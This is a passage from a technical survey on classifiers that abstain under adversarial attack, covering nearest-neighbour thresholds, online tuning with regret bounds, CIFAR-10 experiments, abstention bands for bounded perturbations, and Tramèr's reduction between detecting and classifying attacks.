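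$R$ counts wrong labels under attack, while $A$ counts abstentions without one, so a single input can add to both. This happens when the classifier abstains on the unaltered input but the attacker can move that input close to a wrong-class example. The objective can therefore be as high as $1 + c$, whereas Chow's never exceeds 1. Abstention can also be worthwhile at higher values of $c$ here than it was for Chow, whose two-class rule never abstains once $c$ is above one half. With ten equally common classes, any classifier that must answer has a robust error of at least 90% against this attacker, so even abstaining on everything gives a lower objective for any $c$ below 0.9.

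Robust error never decreases as $\tau$ grows. If an attack succeeds at some threshold, the altered input's nearest neighbour is a wrong-class example within that distance. A larger threshold doesn't change the nearest neighbour, and the rule still answers, so the attack still succeeds. The natural abstention rate falls in steps, because each test input switches from "don't know" to an answer when $\tau$ passes its nearest-neighbour distance. With $b$ test inputs, each switch lowers the rate by $1/b$, so the rate drops at no more than $b$ values of $\tau$.

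These two facts make the search short. Between two jumps, $A$ is constant and $R$ can only rise, so the best threshold in each stretch is the smallest one. The learner has to try only zero and the values just above the test inputs' nearest-neighbour distances. Suppose that five test inputs have nearest neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.4, and that the robust error is as follows:

| $\tau$ | Robust error | Natural abstention rate | Objective, $c = 0.5$ | Objective, $c = 0.1$ |
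|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| just above 0.2 | 0% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| just above 0.5 | 1% | 60% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| just above 0.6 | 2% | 40% | 0.22 | **0.06** |
| just above 1.1 | 8% | 20% | **0.18** | 0.10 |
| just above 2.4 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When $c$ is small, the best choice is to abstain on the two most isolated inputs. At the larger $c$, it's better to answer one of them. A designer with a fixed limit on natural abstentions doesn't need $c$ and can use the sorted distances to find the smallest threshold that respects the limit. By monotonicity, no larger threshold has a lower robust error.

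### One threshold for many tasks

Suppose that a company supplies the same classifier to one hospital after another. Each hospital's scans differ somewhat from the last one's, and the company has to set the threshold before it sees them. Balcan and colleagues model this as a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner picks $\tau_t$, a new batch of $b$ inputs arrives, and the learner incurs the loss $\ell_t(\tau_t)$, which is the robust Chow objective on that batch. It then sees the whole function $\ell_t$, including the losses that other thresholds would have had. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight:

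$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\tau_t) - \min_\tau \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\tau)\right].$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per batch approaches that of the best fixed threshold.

The learner can observe the whole function without waiting for a real attacker. The batches contain unaltered inputs, so once the learner has their true labels, it can simulate the attacks at every threshold. But the simulation is only as accurate as its model of random directions, and the labels may be expensive.

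This way of tuning belongs to data-driven algorithm design, which Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden introduced to theoretical computer science in 2016 and which Maria-Florina Balcan and others have since extended. Classical analysis rates an algorithm by its worst case over all inputs. Data-driven design starts with a family of algorithms that differ in some adjustable setting, and treats choosing the setting as a learning task. Each problem from the application is an example, each setting is a hypothesis, and the error is how badly the algorithm performs on a problem. Researchers have applied the idea to clustering, integer programming and regularised regression, among other problems. Practitioners call the same activity hyperparameter tuning and mostly try a grid of values, which comes with no guarantee when performance can jump between two neighbouring values, as it does here.

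### Why the jumps must spread out

Any tuning method can fail when the loss jumps as the threshold changes. Suppose each round's loss is 0 on one side of a jump and 1 on the other. An opponent can put each new jump in the middle of the interval where all earlier losses were 0, and toss a coin to decide which side gets the 0. Any learner then has an average loss of 1/2 per round, while the thresholds in the remaining interval have a total loss of 0, so the expected regret after $T$ rounds is $T/2$.

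The opponent succeeds by crowding the jumps into an ever smaller interval. In *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017), Maria-Florina Balcan, Travis Dick and Ellen Vitercik rule this out with a condition they call dispersion. A sequence of loss functions is $(w,k)$-dispersed if no interval of length $w$ contains jumps from more than $k$ of them. For example, if 1,000 loss functions are $(0.01, 5)$-dispersed, then at least 995 of them have no jump in any given interval of length 0.01. Each function must also be $L$-Lipschitz between jumps, so moving the threshold by $w$ without crossing a jump changes the loss by at most $Lw$.

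The learner uses a continuous version of exponential weights, a standard method for choosing among experts. It works as follows:

1. Give every threshold between 0 and a maximum $\tau_{\max}$ the weight 1.
2. In each round, draw $\tau_t$ at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing $\ell_t$, convert it to a utility between 0 and 1, $u_t(\tau) = 1 - \ell_t(\tau)/(1+c)$.
4. Multiply the weight of each threshold by $e^{\lambda u_t(\tau)}$, where $\lambda$ is a step size, and go on to the next round.

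Thresholds that would have done well gain weight, and the learner draws them more often. To see why dispersion is enough, compare the total weight at the end with the total at the start. Let $U$ be the total utility of the best fixed threshold and $P$ the learner's expected total. Take an interval of width $w$ that contains the best threshold. In all but $k$ rounds, no jump falls inside it, so every threshold in it has a utility within $Lw$ of the best one's. In the other rounds, it loses at most 1. The interval began with a share $w/\tau_{\max}$ of the weight, so the total has grown by a factor of at least

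$$\frac{w}{\tau_{\max}}\,e^{\lambda (U - k - LwT)}.$$

The total can't grow much faster than the learner's own utility allows, because the learner draws thresholds in proportion to their weights. For $\lambda \leq 1$, it grows by a factor of at most $e^{(\lambda+\lambda^2)P}$. Combining the two, taking logarithms and using $P \leq T$ gives

$$U - P \;\leq\; \lambda T + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\tau_{\max}}{w} + k + LwT.$$

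With $\lambda = \sqrt{\ln(\tau_{\max}/w)/T}$, the first two terms add up to $2\sqrt{T\ln(\tau_{\max}/w)}$. A narrow interval keeps $k$ and $LwT$ small but starts with little weight. The starting weight affects the bound only through the logarithm, so the analysis can use a very narrow interval.

### The regret bound for the abstention threshold

It remains to show that the robust Chow objectives are dispersed. The robust error contributes no jumps as long as $\tau_{\max}$ is much smaller than $r$, the smallest distance between points with different labels. Raising the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau + d\tau$ helps the attacker only if the random subspace passes a wrong-class example at a distance between those two values. The geometry of the last section shows that this is unlikely, and adding up over $m$ training examples gives

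$$L = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2-n_3-1}}{r^{\,n_2-n_3}}\right).$$

The condition on $\tau_{\max}$ is essential. If an input's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class, the attack is certain to succeed once $\tau$ exceeds the distance to that neighbour, and the robust error jumps too.

The natural abstention rate, as a function of $\tau$, jumps at the nearest-neighbour distances of the test inputs. Such a distance falls between $\tau$ and $\tau + w$ only if some training example lies in the shell around the test input with inner radius $\tau$ and outer radius $\tau + w$. If the density of the data is at most $\kappa$ everywhere, each training example lies in this shell with probability $O(\kappa\,\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2-1}w)$. With $m$ training examples, a batch of $b$ test inputs therefore has on average $O(\kappa\, b\, m\, w\,\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2-1})$ jumps in the interval. Over $T$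 rounds, with high probability, every interval of width $w$ contains at most $T$ times this many jumps, plus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

Balcan and colleagues then choose

$$w = \frac{1}{\kappa\, b\, m\,\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2-1}\sqrt{T}},$$

which makes the expected number of jumps in the interval about $\sqrt{T}$ and keeps $LwT$ at the same order in $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected regret is

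$$O\!\left(\sqrt{n_2\,T\,\log\frac{\kappa\, m\, b\,\tau_{\max} T}{\delta}}\right).$$

Regret per batch therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the number of training examples and the batch size affect it only logarithmically. The factor $n_2$ is partly a matter of presentation, since the proof's last line instead has $\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2}$ inside the logarithm. If $\kappa\,\tau_{\max}^{\,n_2} = 1$, with 50,000 training examples, batches of 100 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on regret per batch is about 0.48 after 100 batches and 0.05 after 10,000, ignoring the unspecified constant. Since the best settings in practice have losses of a few hundredths, the guarantee is informative only for a designer with thousands of tasks.

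The learner often can't calculate $R(\tau)$ exactly, but can estimate it from $s$ randomly drawn subspaces. The estimate has jumps, but the randomness of the subspaces spreads them out, and the bound gains only a factor of $s$ inside the logarithm. The batches may come from different distributions, even ones an adversary chooses, provided that each has a density of at most $\kappa$. The theorem doesn't apply if the learner sees only the loss of the threshold it used, and the paper leaves that case open.

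The nearest-neighbour rule works best on data near a few clusters or a low-dimensional surface, but the density condition fits such data badly. Data exactly on such a surface have no finite density in the full feature space. If the data form a layer of thickness $h$ around a $k$-dimensional surface, $\kappa$ is of order $h^{-(n_2-k)}$, which is huge, but its logarithm is only $(n_2-k)\ln(1/h)$. A weaker condition than the theorem assumes is also enough for the proof: nearest-neighbour distances must not concentrate near the best threshold. This can be true of data on a line, as in the next example.

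### An example with an exact answer

Balcan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to examine how much the best threshold varies from task to task. Class A is spread evenly over a segment of length $D$, and class B over another segment of length $D$ on the same line. The gap between the segments, $r$, is much longer than $D$. The learner has $m$ training examples of each class, and the attacker can move an input any distance along a random line.

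A line at angle $\theta$ to the segments passes a wrong-class example at a distance of about $r\sin\theta$. The attacker succeeds when this is less than $\tau$, which is true of a share $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\tau/r)$ of all lines. For small $\tau$, then,

$$R(\tau) \approx \frac{2\tau}{\pi r}.$$

(The published proof has half this value, because it treats the attack as a one-way ray. The theorem's own condition for a zero threshold fits a two-way line, which is also what the attack model specifies, so the calculation here uses a line throughout.)

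The classifier abstains on a natural input if none of the $m$ examples of its class lies within $\tau$. For an input well inside its segment, each example misses the surrounding stretch of length $2\tau$ with probability $1 - 2\tau/D$. Inputs near an end have less of the segment around them. Write $a = \tau/D$ for the threshold as a share of the segment's length. Averaging over all positions gives, for $a$ up to one half,

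$$A(\tau) = \frac{2(1-a)^{m+1} + (m-1)(1-2a)^{m+1}}{m+1}.$$

At $\tau = 0$, a small increase in the threshold raises robust error at the rate $2/(\pi r)$ and lowers the cost of abstention at the rate $2cm/D$. If $m \leq D/(\pi c r)$, the increase isn't worth it, and the best policy is to abstain on everything. For example, with $D = 1$, $r = 10$ and $c = 0.001$, this is the case for up to 31 examples per class. With more examples, the best threshold solves

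$$(1-a)^m + (m-1)(1-2a)^m = \frac{D}{\pi c r}.$$

For large $m$, the left side is close to $m\,e^{-2m\tau/D}$, and so

$$\tau^* \approx \frac{D}{2m}\,\ln\frac{\pi c r m}{D}.$$

This agrees with the order $D\log(\pi c r m/D)/m$ in the theorem and adds the constant. For $D = 1$, $r = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, solving the equation numerically gives a best threshold of 0.029 with 100 examples per class and 0.004 with 1,000. The table shows the effect of using the threshold meant for the other sample size.

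| Examples per class | $\tau$ | Robust error | Natural abstention rate | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.029 (best) | 0.18% | 0.34% | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.03% | 45% | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.18% | 0% | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 (best) | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.0003 |

A threshold that is too small gives a loss about twenty times the optimum, and one that is too large about six times. The best threshold depends much more on the spacing of the training examples than on the gap between the classes. Ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of seven, whereas a gap ten times as wide raises it by only about 40% at $m = 100$. A single threshold can therefore do badly for tasks with very different numbers of examples, even when regret is low, because regret only compares the learner with the best single threshold.

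### A separate threshold for each training example

The same problem arises within one task if some classes are more spread out than others. In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues give a rule that sets a separate threshold for every example. The learner splits its labelled data into two sets. Each example in the first set gets a threshold equal to its distance from the nearest example in the second set with a different label. A new input takes the label of its nearest neighbour in the first set if it's within that neighbour's threshold.

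An error occurs only if the new input has a different label from some stored example and is closer to it than every example in the second set whose label also differs from the stored example's. The new input and the $m_2$ examples in the second set are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new input is the closest differently labelled point to a given stored example with probability at most $1/(m_2+1)$. Summing over the $m_1$ stored examples gives an error probability of at most $m_1/(m_2+1)$.

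The theorem requires $m_2 = m_1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ over the first set. For 1,000 stored examples and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is 400,000 labelled examples. But the argument holds for any fixed first set, so $m_1/\varepsilon$ examples, or 20,000 here, are enough.

This guarantee covers only natural inputs. The rule lets each ball extend to the nearest known example of another class, so a wrong-class input may lie just outside it. The bounds on the attacker's success are then of little use, because they require the threshold to be clearly smaller than the distance to the target.

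### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Balcan and colleagues tested the single-threshold rule on CIFAR-10, using methods from around 2020 and ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards. They trained the network to produce 512 features by contrastive learning, which moves the features of related images closer together and those of other images further apart. Related images are altered copies of the same photograph in the self-supervised version and photographs with the same label in the supervised version. The supervised features separate the classes better. With them, the nearest training example has the right label for 94.3% of the data, compared with 84.5% for the self-supervised features.

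The attacker could move features any distance along one random line. To find out whether an attack exists, the program checks, for each wrong-class training example, the part of the line that is closer to that example than to any example of the true class. An attack exists if any such part comes within $\tau$ of its wrong-class example. This finds every successful attack on the nearest-neighbour rule. For comparison, the authors trained a linear classifier on the same features.

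| Features | Classifier | Wrong labels, no attack | Robust error | Natural abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | linear | 5.6% | 100% | none |
| Supervised | $\tau = 2$, $\sigma = 0$ | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 0$ | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | $\tau = \sigma = 2$ | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Supervised | $\tau = \sigma = 3$ | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
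| Self-supervised | linear | 8.9% | 100% | none |
| Self-supervised | $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 0$ | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised | $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 2.7$ | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Self-supervised | $\tau = \sigma = 3$ | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |

Letting the linear classifier abstain near its boundary wouldn't help, because the attacker can move the features far past the boundary, where the classifier is most confident.

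The nearest-neighbour rule works only if the learner also deletes outliers, which $\sigma$ controls. Without deletion, the supervised features have a robust error of 33.4% at $\tau = 2$, even though the theory predicts almost none when the classes are well separated. A few wrong-class examples in the middle of a cluster are enough to explain this. When the learner deletes examples within distance 2 of an example from another class, robust error falls to 4.8%. The learner mislabels 4.1% of inputs even without an attack, which accounts for most of the remaining error.

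For a fixed $\sigma$, robust error never falls as the threshold $\tau$ grows, and with $\sigma = 0$ it rises. Moving from $\tau = \sigma = 2$ to $\tau = \sigma = 3$ lowers robust error because the larger $\sigma$ removes more of the attacker's targets. It also removes examples that natural inputs must be near to avoid abstention, so the abstention rate triples.

Which of these two settings is better depends on $c$. Their objectives are $0.048 + 0.033c$ and $0.028 + 0.106c$, which are equal at

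$$c = \frac{0.048 - 0.028}{0.106 - 0.033} \approx 0.27.$$

Setting $\tau = \sigma = 2$ is better above this cost, and $\tau = \sigma = 3$ is better below it. At the cheque reader's $c = 0.2$, the objective is 0.055 for $\tau = \sigma = 2$ and 0.049 for $\tau = \sigma = 3$, so the larger values are slightly better. If $c$ is below about 0.03, abstaining on every input gives a lower objective than either setting.

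The authors also tried a faster attack that scales to larger subspaces. It projects each training example onto the attacker's subspace and checks only the resulting points. With supervised features and $\tau = 0.8$, robust error rose from 2.3% for a single direction to 7.0% for 100 dimensions and 14.2% for 200. These figures are lower bounds, because the attack can miss. Against the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which has no threshold, it finds a wrong label for only 6.5% of inputs when the attacker has one direction, while the exact attack succeeds on almost all of them.

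In all these tests, the program moved the feature vectors directly and never altered an image. The results confirm that the rule resists the attacker in the model, but they don't measure its resistance to someone who changes pixels, because pixel changes may affect the features in ways that are far from random. The experiment also didn't test the online algorithm, since the authors chose $\tau$ and $\sigma$ from a grid.

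### Tuning several settings at once

The regret bound covers $\tau$ alone, but the experiment shows that $\sigma$ matters at least as much. Balcan and colleagues name the joint tuning of several parameters as a direction for research, and there has been progress on the general problem since then. The newer papers assume that tasks are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The learner picks the settings that did best on past tasks and wants them to do nearly as well on new ones. The number of tasks it needs is of order

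$$\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\text{pseudo-dimension} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $H$ bounds the loss, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess, and the pseudo-dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values.

Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025), in *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks*, study a single setting of a network whose weights are retrained for every task. A small change in the setting can lead to completely different weights, so performance has no simple formula. They assume that performance is piecewise polynomial in the setting and the weights together. From this they bound the number of jumps and local peaks in performance as the setting varies, using the best weights for each value, which bounds the pseudo-dimension. One application is a setting that blends two activation functions,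 the simple non-linear steps inside a network.

The extension to several settings came with Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*. They write the statement "the loss is at least this large" as a logical formula made of polynomial inequalities, and then use a classical algorithm to eliminate the weights from it. Their method also allows the learner to train on one objective and judge the result on another, as practitioners do when they use a separate validation set. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, sharpen the result. For $p$ settings, $d$ trained weights, and a loss with $T_f$ polynomial pieces, $M_f$ boundaries and degree at most $\Delta_f$, they prove a pseudo-dimension of at most order

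$$p\log T_f + p\,d\log(M_f + d) + p\,d\log \Delta_f$$

when training and evaluation use the same objective. The earlier bound had $p^2$ in place of $p$ in the last term. Lower bounds show that the dependence on the number of pieces and the degree can't be improved in general, and that the dependence on the number of boundaries is nearly right.

The product $p\,d$ is a problem for neural networks because, in the worst case, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to the number of weights, and nobody has millions of related tasks. Nguyen and Nguyen and Le and colleagues work out detailed examples only for much smaller problems, such as choosing the penalty weights in the group lasso, a form of linear regression that can drop whole groups of variables.

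These theorems don't address $\tau$ and $\sigma$ specifically, but the nearest-neighbour rule is an easier case, because it has no weights to train once the features are fixed. A direct count is enough. In a task with $m$ training examples, $\sigma$ matters only through which examples it deletes, and as it grows, this changes at most $m$ times. For each resulting training set, the estimated objective changes at no more than $b(s+1)$ values of $\tau$, one for each of the $b$ test inputs' abstentions and one for each pairing of an input with one of the $s$ sampled subspaces. Across $N$ tasks, the two settings can therefore produce at most

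$$(Nm+1)\,(Nb(s+1)+1)$$

different patterns of losses. A pseudo-dimension of $N$ would require $2^N$ patterns. With 50,000 training examples, 100 test inputs and 100 subspaces per task, this is impossible for $N$ above 39. Leaving constants aside, about 17,000 tasks are then enough to choose both settings to within 0.05 of the best pair, which is similar to the number that the regret bound requires for $\tau$ alone.

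In the online game, dispersion fails completely for $\sigma$ if every batch uses the same training set, because the deletions, and therefore the jumps, happen at the same values of $\sigma$ in every round. But the learner then has at most $m+1$ different training sets to consider, so it can run the exponential-weights algorithm on one copy of the interval $[0, \tau_{\max}]$ for each of them. Deleting examples never brings the classes closer together, so the assumptions still hold for every copy. Each copy starts with a share $1/(m+1)$ of the weight, so tuning $\sigma$ as well adds only a factor of $m+1$ inside the logarithm.

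## Abstaining under small, bounded perturbations

The attacker in the last two sections could move features any distance, but only along random directions. Most research on adversarial robustness instead assumes an attacker who can choose any direction but can move the input by at most a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, called the budget. Abstention still lowers robust error against this attacker, but if the classes overlap, the classifier must also abstain on a considerable share of unaltered inputs.

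Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The negatives are centred at $-2$ and the positives at $+2$, and an attacker can move any input by up to 1. A classifier with its boundary at 0 mislabels a negative input only if it lies above 0, which gives an error rate of 2.3%. The attacker can push every negative above $-1$ across the boundary, so robust error is 15.9%. If the classifier instead abstains between $-1$ and 1, the attacker has to move a negative past 1, which is possible only if it started above 0. Robust error falls to 2.3%, but the classifier abstains on 15.7% of natural inputs.

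| Abstains within this distance of 0 | Robust error | Natural abstention rate | Wrong labels, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 30.8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.003% |

If an abstention counts $c$ times as much as an error, robust error plus $c$ times the natural abstention rate is lowest when the abstention band extends about $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3}\ln c$ from the midpoint. At $c = 0.2$ this distance is 1.03, whereas Chow's rule, which does not account for the attacker, would abstain only within 0.35 of the midpoint.

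### The price of a wider band

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this trade-off doesn't depend on how the designer chooses the abstention region. They consider two classes with shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ and densities $f_0$ and $f_1$. The classifier's fixed boundaries divide the space into $R_0$ and $R_1$, and it abstains on a region $R_a$ that may overlap both. The attacker changes the densities to $\tilde f_0$ and $\tilde f_1$. Their two metrics are

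$$e_{\text{nom}} = p_0\int_{R_1\cup R_a} f_0 + p_1\int_{R_0\cup R_a} f_1, \qquad e_{\text{adv}} = p_0\int_{R_1\setminus R_a}\tilde f_0 + p_1\int_{R_0\setminus R_a}\tilde f_1.$$

The nominal error $e_{\text{nom}}$, which Laidlaw and Feizi call natural error, is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. The adversarial error $e_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of altered inputs that it mislabels. In the example above, abstaining between $-1$ and 1 raises nominal error from 2.3% to 15.9% and lowers adversarial error from 15.9% to 2.3%.

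The theorem states that if the designer enlarges $R_a$ on both sides of the boundary without moving the boundary, nominal error strictly increases and adversarial error strictly decreases. The proof takes the difference between each error before and after the change. The added region contains some natural inputs that the classifier used to label correctly, which now count as nominal errors, and some altered inputs that it used to mislabel, which no longer count as adversarial errors.

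The strict inequalities require that both kinds of input occur in the added region. In the first section's ten-input example, the band from 44 to 56 lay in an empty gap between the classes, so it removed all robust error without worsening the other metric. The theorem also compares only nested regions, so a well-placed region could still be better on both metrics than a badly placed one. Moving the boundary and the band together might also help, but Al Makdah and colleagues leave that question open.

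For inputs on a line, they derive a condition for the best placement of the abstention bands, given a limit on nominal error. The best bands reach that limit, and slightly widening any band at either edge must prevent the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise the designer could reduce adversarial error within the same limit by widening at one edge and narrowing at another. This calculation requires the densities before and after the attack, which a designer rarely has.

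### Abstaining near the boundary

An input space with thousands of dimensions has no obvious midpoint to place a band around. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi proposed generalising the band directly by training a classifier that always answers, then abstaining on any input within a distance $\gamma$ of its decision boundary.

The signed distance of a labelled input is its distance from the boundary, negated if the classifier mislabels it. Let $F(t)$ be the share of natural inputs whose signed distance is below $t$. The rule fails to give the correct label to a share $F(\gamma)$ of natural inputs. An attack succeeds only if the altered input ends up on the wrong side of the boundary and more than $\gamma$ from it. A move of length $\varepsilon$ changes the signed distance by at most $\varepsilon$, so the input must have started below $\varepsilon - \gamma$, and robust error is at most $F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$.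 In the Gaussian example with $\gamma = 1$, these are 15.9% and 2.3%, as before.

A designer can therefore estimate both error rates for every $\gamma$ from one curve, and needs only labelled samples to draw it. Laidlaw and Feizi did this by attacking a trained network at several distances and fitting a normal distribution to the results. The predicted natural error was close to the measured error, and the bound on robust error held. Computing the exact distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary is usually infeasible, so their rule runs an attack on each input and abstains if the attack can change the label within $\gamma$. This is slow, and the rule answers when it should abstain if the attack misses a nearby boundary.

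Their second method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network, with an extra output for "abstain", to choose both the labels and the abstention region. On natural inputs, training rewards the correct label. On attacked inputs, it penalises the network only if the probabilities of the correct label, $p_y$, and of abstention, $p_a$, are both low, for example through the loss $(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacked inputs count. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

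| Method | Correct, no attack | Natural abstention rate | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Boundary distance, $\gamma = 4/255$ | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| Boundary distance, $\gamma = 8/255$ | 49.7% | 47.7% | 11.7% |
| CARL, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 64.4% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, $\lambda = 1$ | 52.8% | 46.5% | 12.1% |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CARL more than halved robust error at equal natural error. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was only one to three percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CARL, since Laidlaw and Feizi tested it with six attacks and the boundary rule with one. The absolute error rates may also be too low. For one version of CARL, the most successful single attack fooled the network on 30.1% of inputs, but at least one of the six succeeded on 35.8%, so a seventh attack would probably raise the total further.

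Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested the boundary-distance rule much more severely, using attacks designed against it. These attacks look for an altered input that gets a wrong label and keeps that label when the rule probes its neighbourhood. They applied the rule to networks that had already been trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), and set $\gamma$ on held-out images so that the classifier would abstain on about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images it labelled correctly. An image counted as a failure if the classifier didn't label it correctly when unaltered, or if an attack could get it mislabelled.

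At a budget of 8/255, the failure rate was 43%, compared with 50% when the same networks abstained on low confidence instead. At 16/255, a larger budget than in training, the better of the two networks failed on 78% of images with the boundary rule and 85% with the confidence rule. The gap was much wider on MNIST, where one network trained at a budget of 0.3 and tested at 0.4 failed on 9.6% of images with the boundary rule and on all of them with the confidence rule. The simple rule from 2019 has therefore performed well against other methods, though the main comparison didn't include CARL. On natural photographs, it prevents only a modest share of failures.

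The rule checks whether one classifier gives the same label throughout a neighbourhood. A later section covers rules that check whether many classifiers agree on a single input.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is unlimited, detecting attacks is easier than classifying the altered images correctly by only a factor of two in the size of the change the attacker may make. Many researchers had built detectors, which are classifiers that abstain when they suspect an attack, because noticing that an image has been altered seems easier than working out what it originally showed. They reported impressive results.

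Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either labels correctly or rejects every altered version within $\varepsilon$. From any such detector, he constructs a classifier that never abstains:

1. Run the detector on the received input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector does label, and output that label.
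3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and the attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The search in step 2 always finds an input that the detector labels, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector labels it. Every input in range is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, so any label the detector gives there is correct, and so the new classifier is correct on $\hat x$. If the detector fails on a share $\beta$ of inputs at budget $\varepsilon$, the classifier fails on at most $\beta$ at budget $\varepsilon/2$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

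The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that gives a label only if the classifier gives that label everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of the received input. This is the boundary-distance rule with $\gamma = \varepsilon/2$. The proof requires a point halfway between any two inputs, which exists under the usual measures of distance between images. In the Gaussian example, a detector that abstains within 0.5 of the midpoint fails on 6.7% of inputs at a budget of 1, the same as the plain classifier's robust error at a budget of 0.5. No classifier can do better at a budget of 0.5, because the attacker can shift the two classes to within 3 of each other, so by the reduction no detector can do better at a budget of 1.

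#### What the reduction implies for published detectors

Step 2 searches a space too large for anyone to run this classifier on real images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so results about how many samples robust classification requires also apply to detection, with the perturbation budget halved. One such result is the sample requirement that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved for data from two normal distributions.

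Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one then known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly withstood attacks of Euclidean length 2.9 on 75% of images. The corresponding classifier would withstand attacks of length 1.45 on 75% of images, when the best known figure was 30%. Another detector reportedly performed well on MNIST even when attacks could be larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace the image with one of a different digit.

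These papers did not claim a breakthrough in classification, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Results for methods with mathematically proven robustness are much more consistent with the reduction. On CIFAR-10, the best provable detector that Tramèr found was robust on 37% of images at 8/255, and the best provable classifier was robust on 39% at 4/255.

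#### What the reduction leaves open

The argument against a detector with excellent results assumes that more computing time at prediction wouldn't make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr has no proof of this, but he gives some evidence. For example, adversarial training already fits the training images perfectly and fails only on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. An efficient version of the reduction would make the assumption unnecessary, but he considers one unlikely with this construction.

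The proof also relies on the triangle inequality, which implies that two steps of length $\varepsilon/2$ never lead further than $\varepsilon$. Stickers and other patches break this rule when measured by the area they alter, since two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one patch of twice the size. The random-direction attacker also breaks it, because two moves along different lines can reach points that no single move could. The reduction therefore doesn't contradict the large benefit of abstention in that model.

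Finally, Tramèr's measure counts an abstention on a natural input as a failure. A designer who accepts such abstentions can reduce wrong labels far below what the factor of two suggests. With a band of 2 on each side, the Gaussian classifier has a robust error of 0.1% and abstains on half of all natural inputs. By Tramèr's measure it fails half the time, so the reduction yields only a classifier that fails up to half the time.

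### Who pays when an attacker forces an abstention

Robust error doesn't count abstentions forced by an attacker, but someone still has to deal with them. If the classifier in a self-driving car rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to set the speed. An attacker may even prefer this outcome, since causing abstentions is easier than causing errors.

In the Gaussian example with the band from $-1$ to 1, the attacker can move any negative above $-2$ into the band. That is half of all inputs. Without the band, 84% of inputs keep their correct label whatever the attacker does, and with it only 50% do. Suppose the inputs are cheques, with the first section's costs of 50 dollars for an error and 10 for a clerk's check. The average cost per input is then as follows:

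| | No band | Band from $-1$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | \$1.14 | \$1.64 |
| Every input attacked, forced abstentions free | \$7.93 | \$1.14 |
| Every input attacked, forced abstentions cost \$10 | \$7.93 | \$5.91 |

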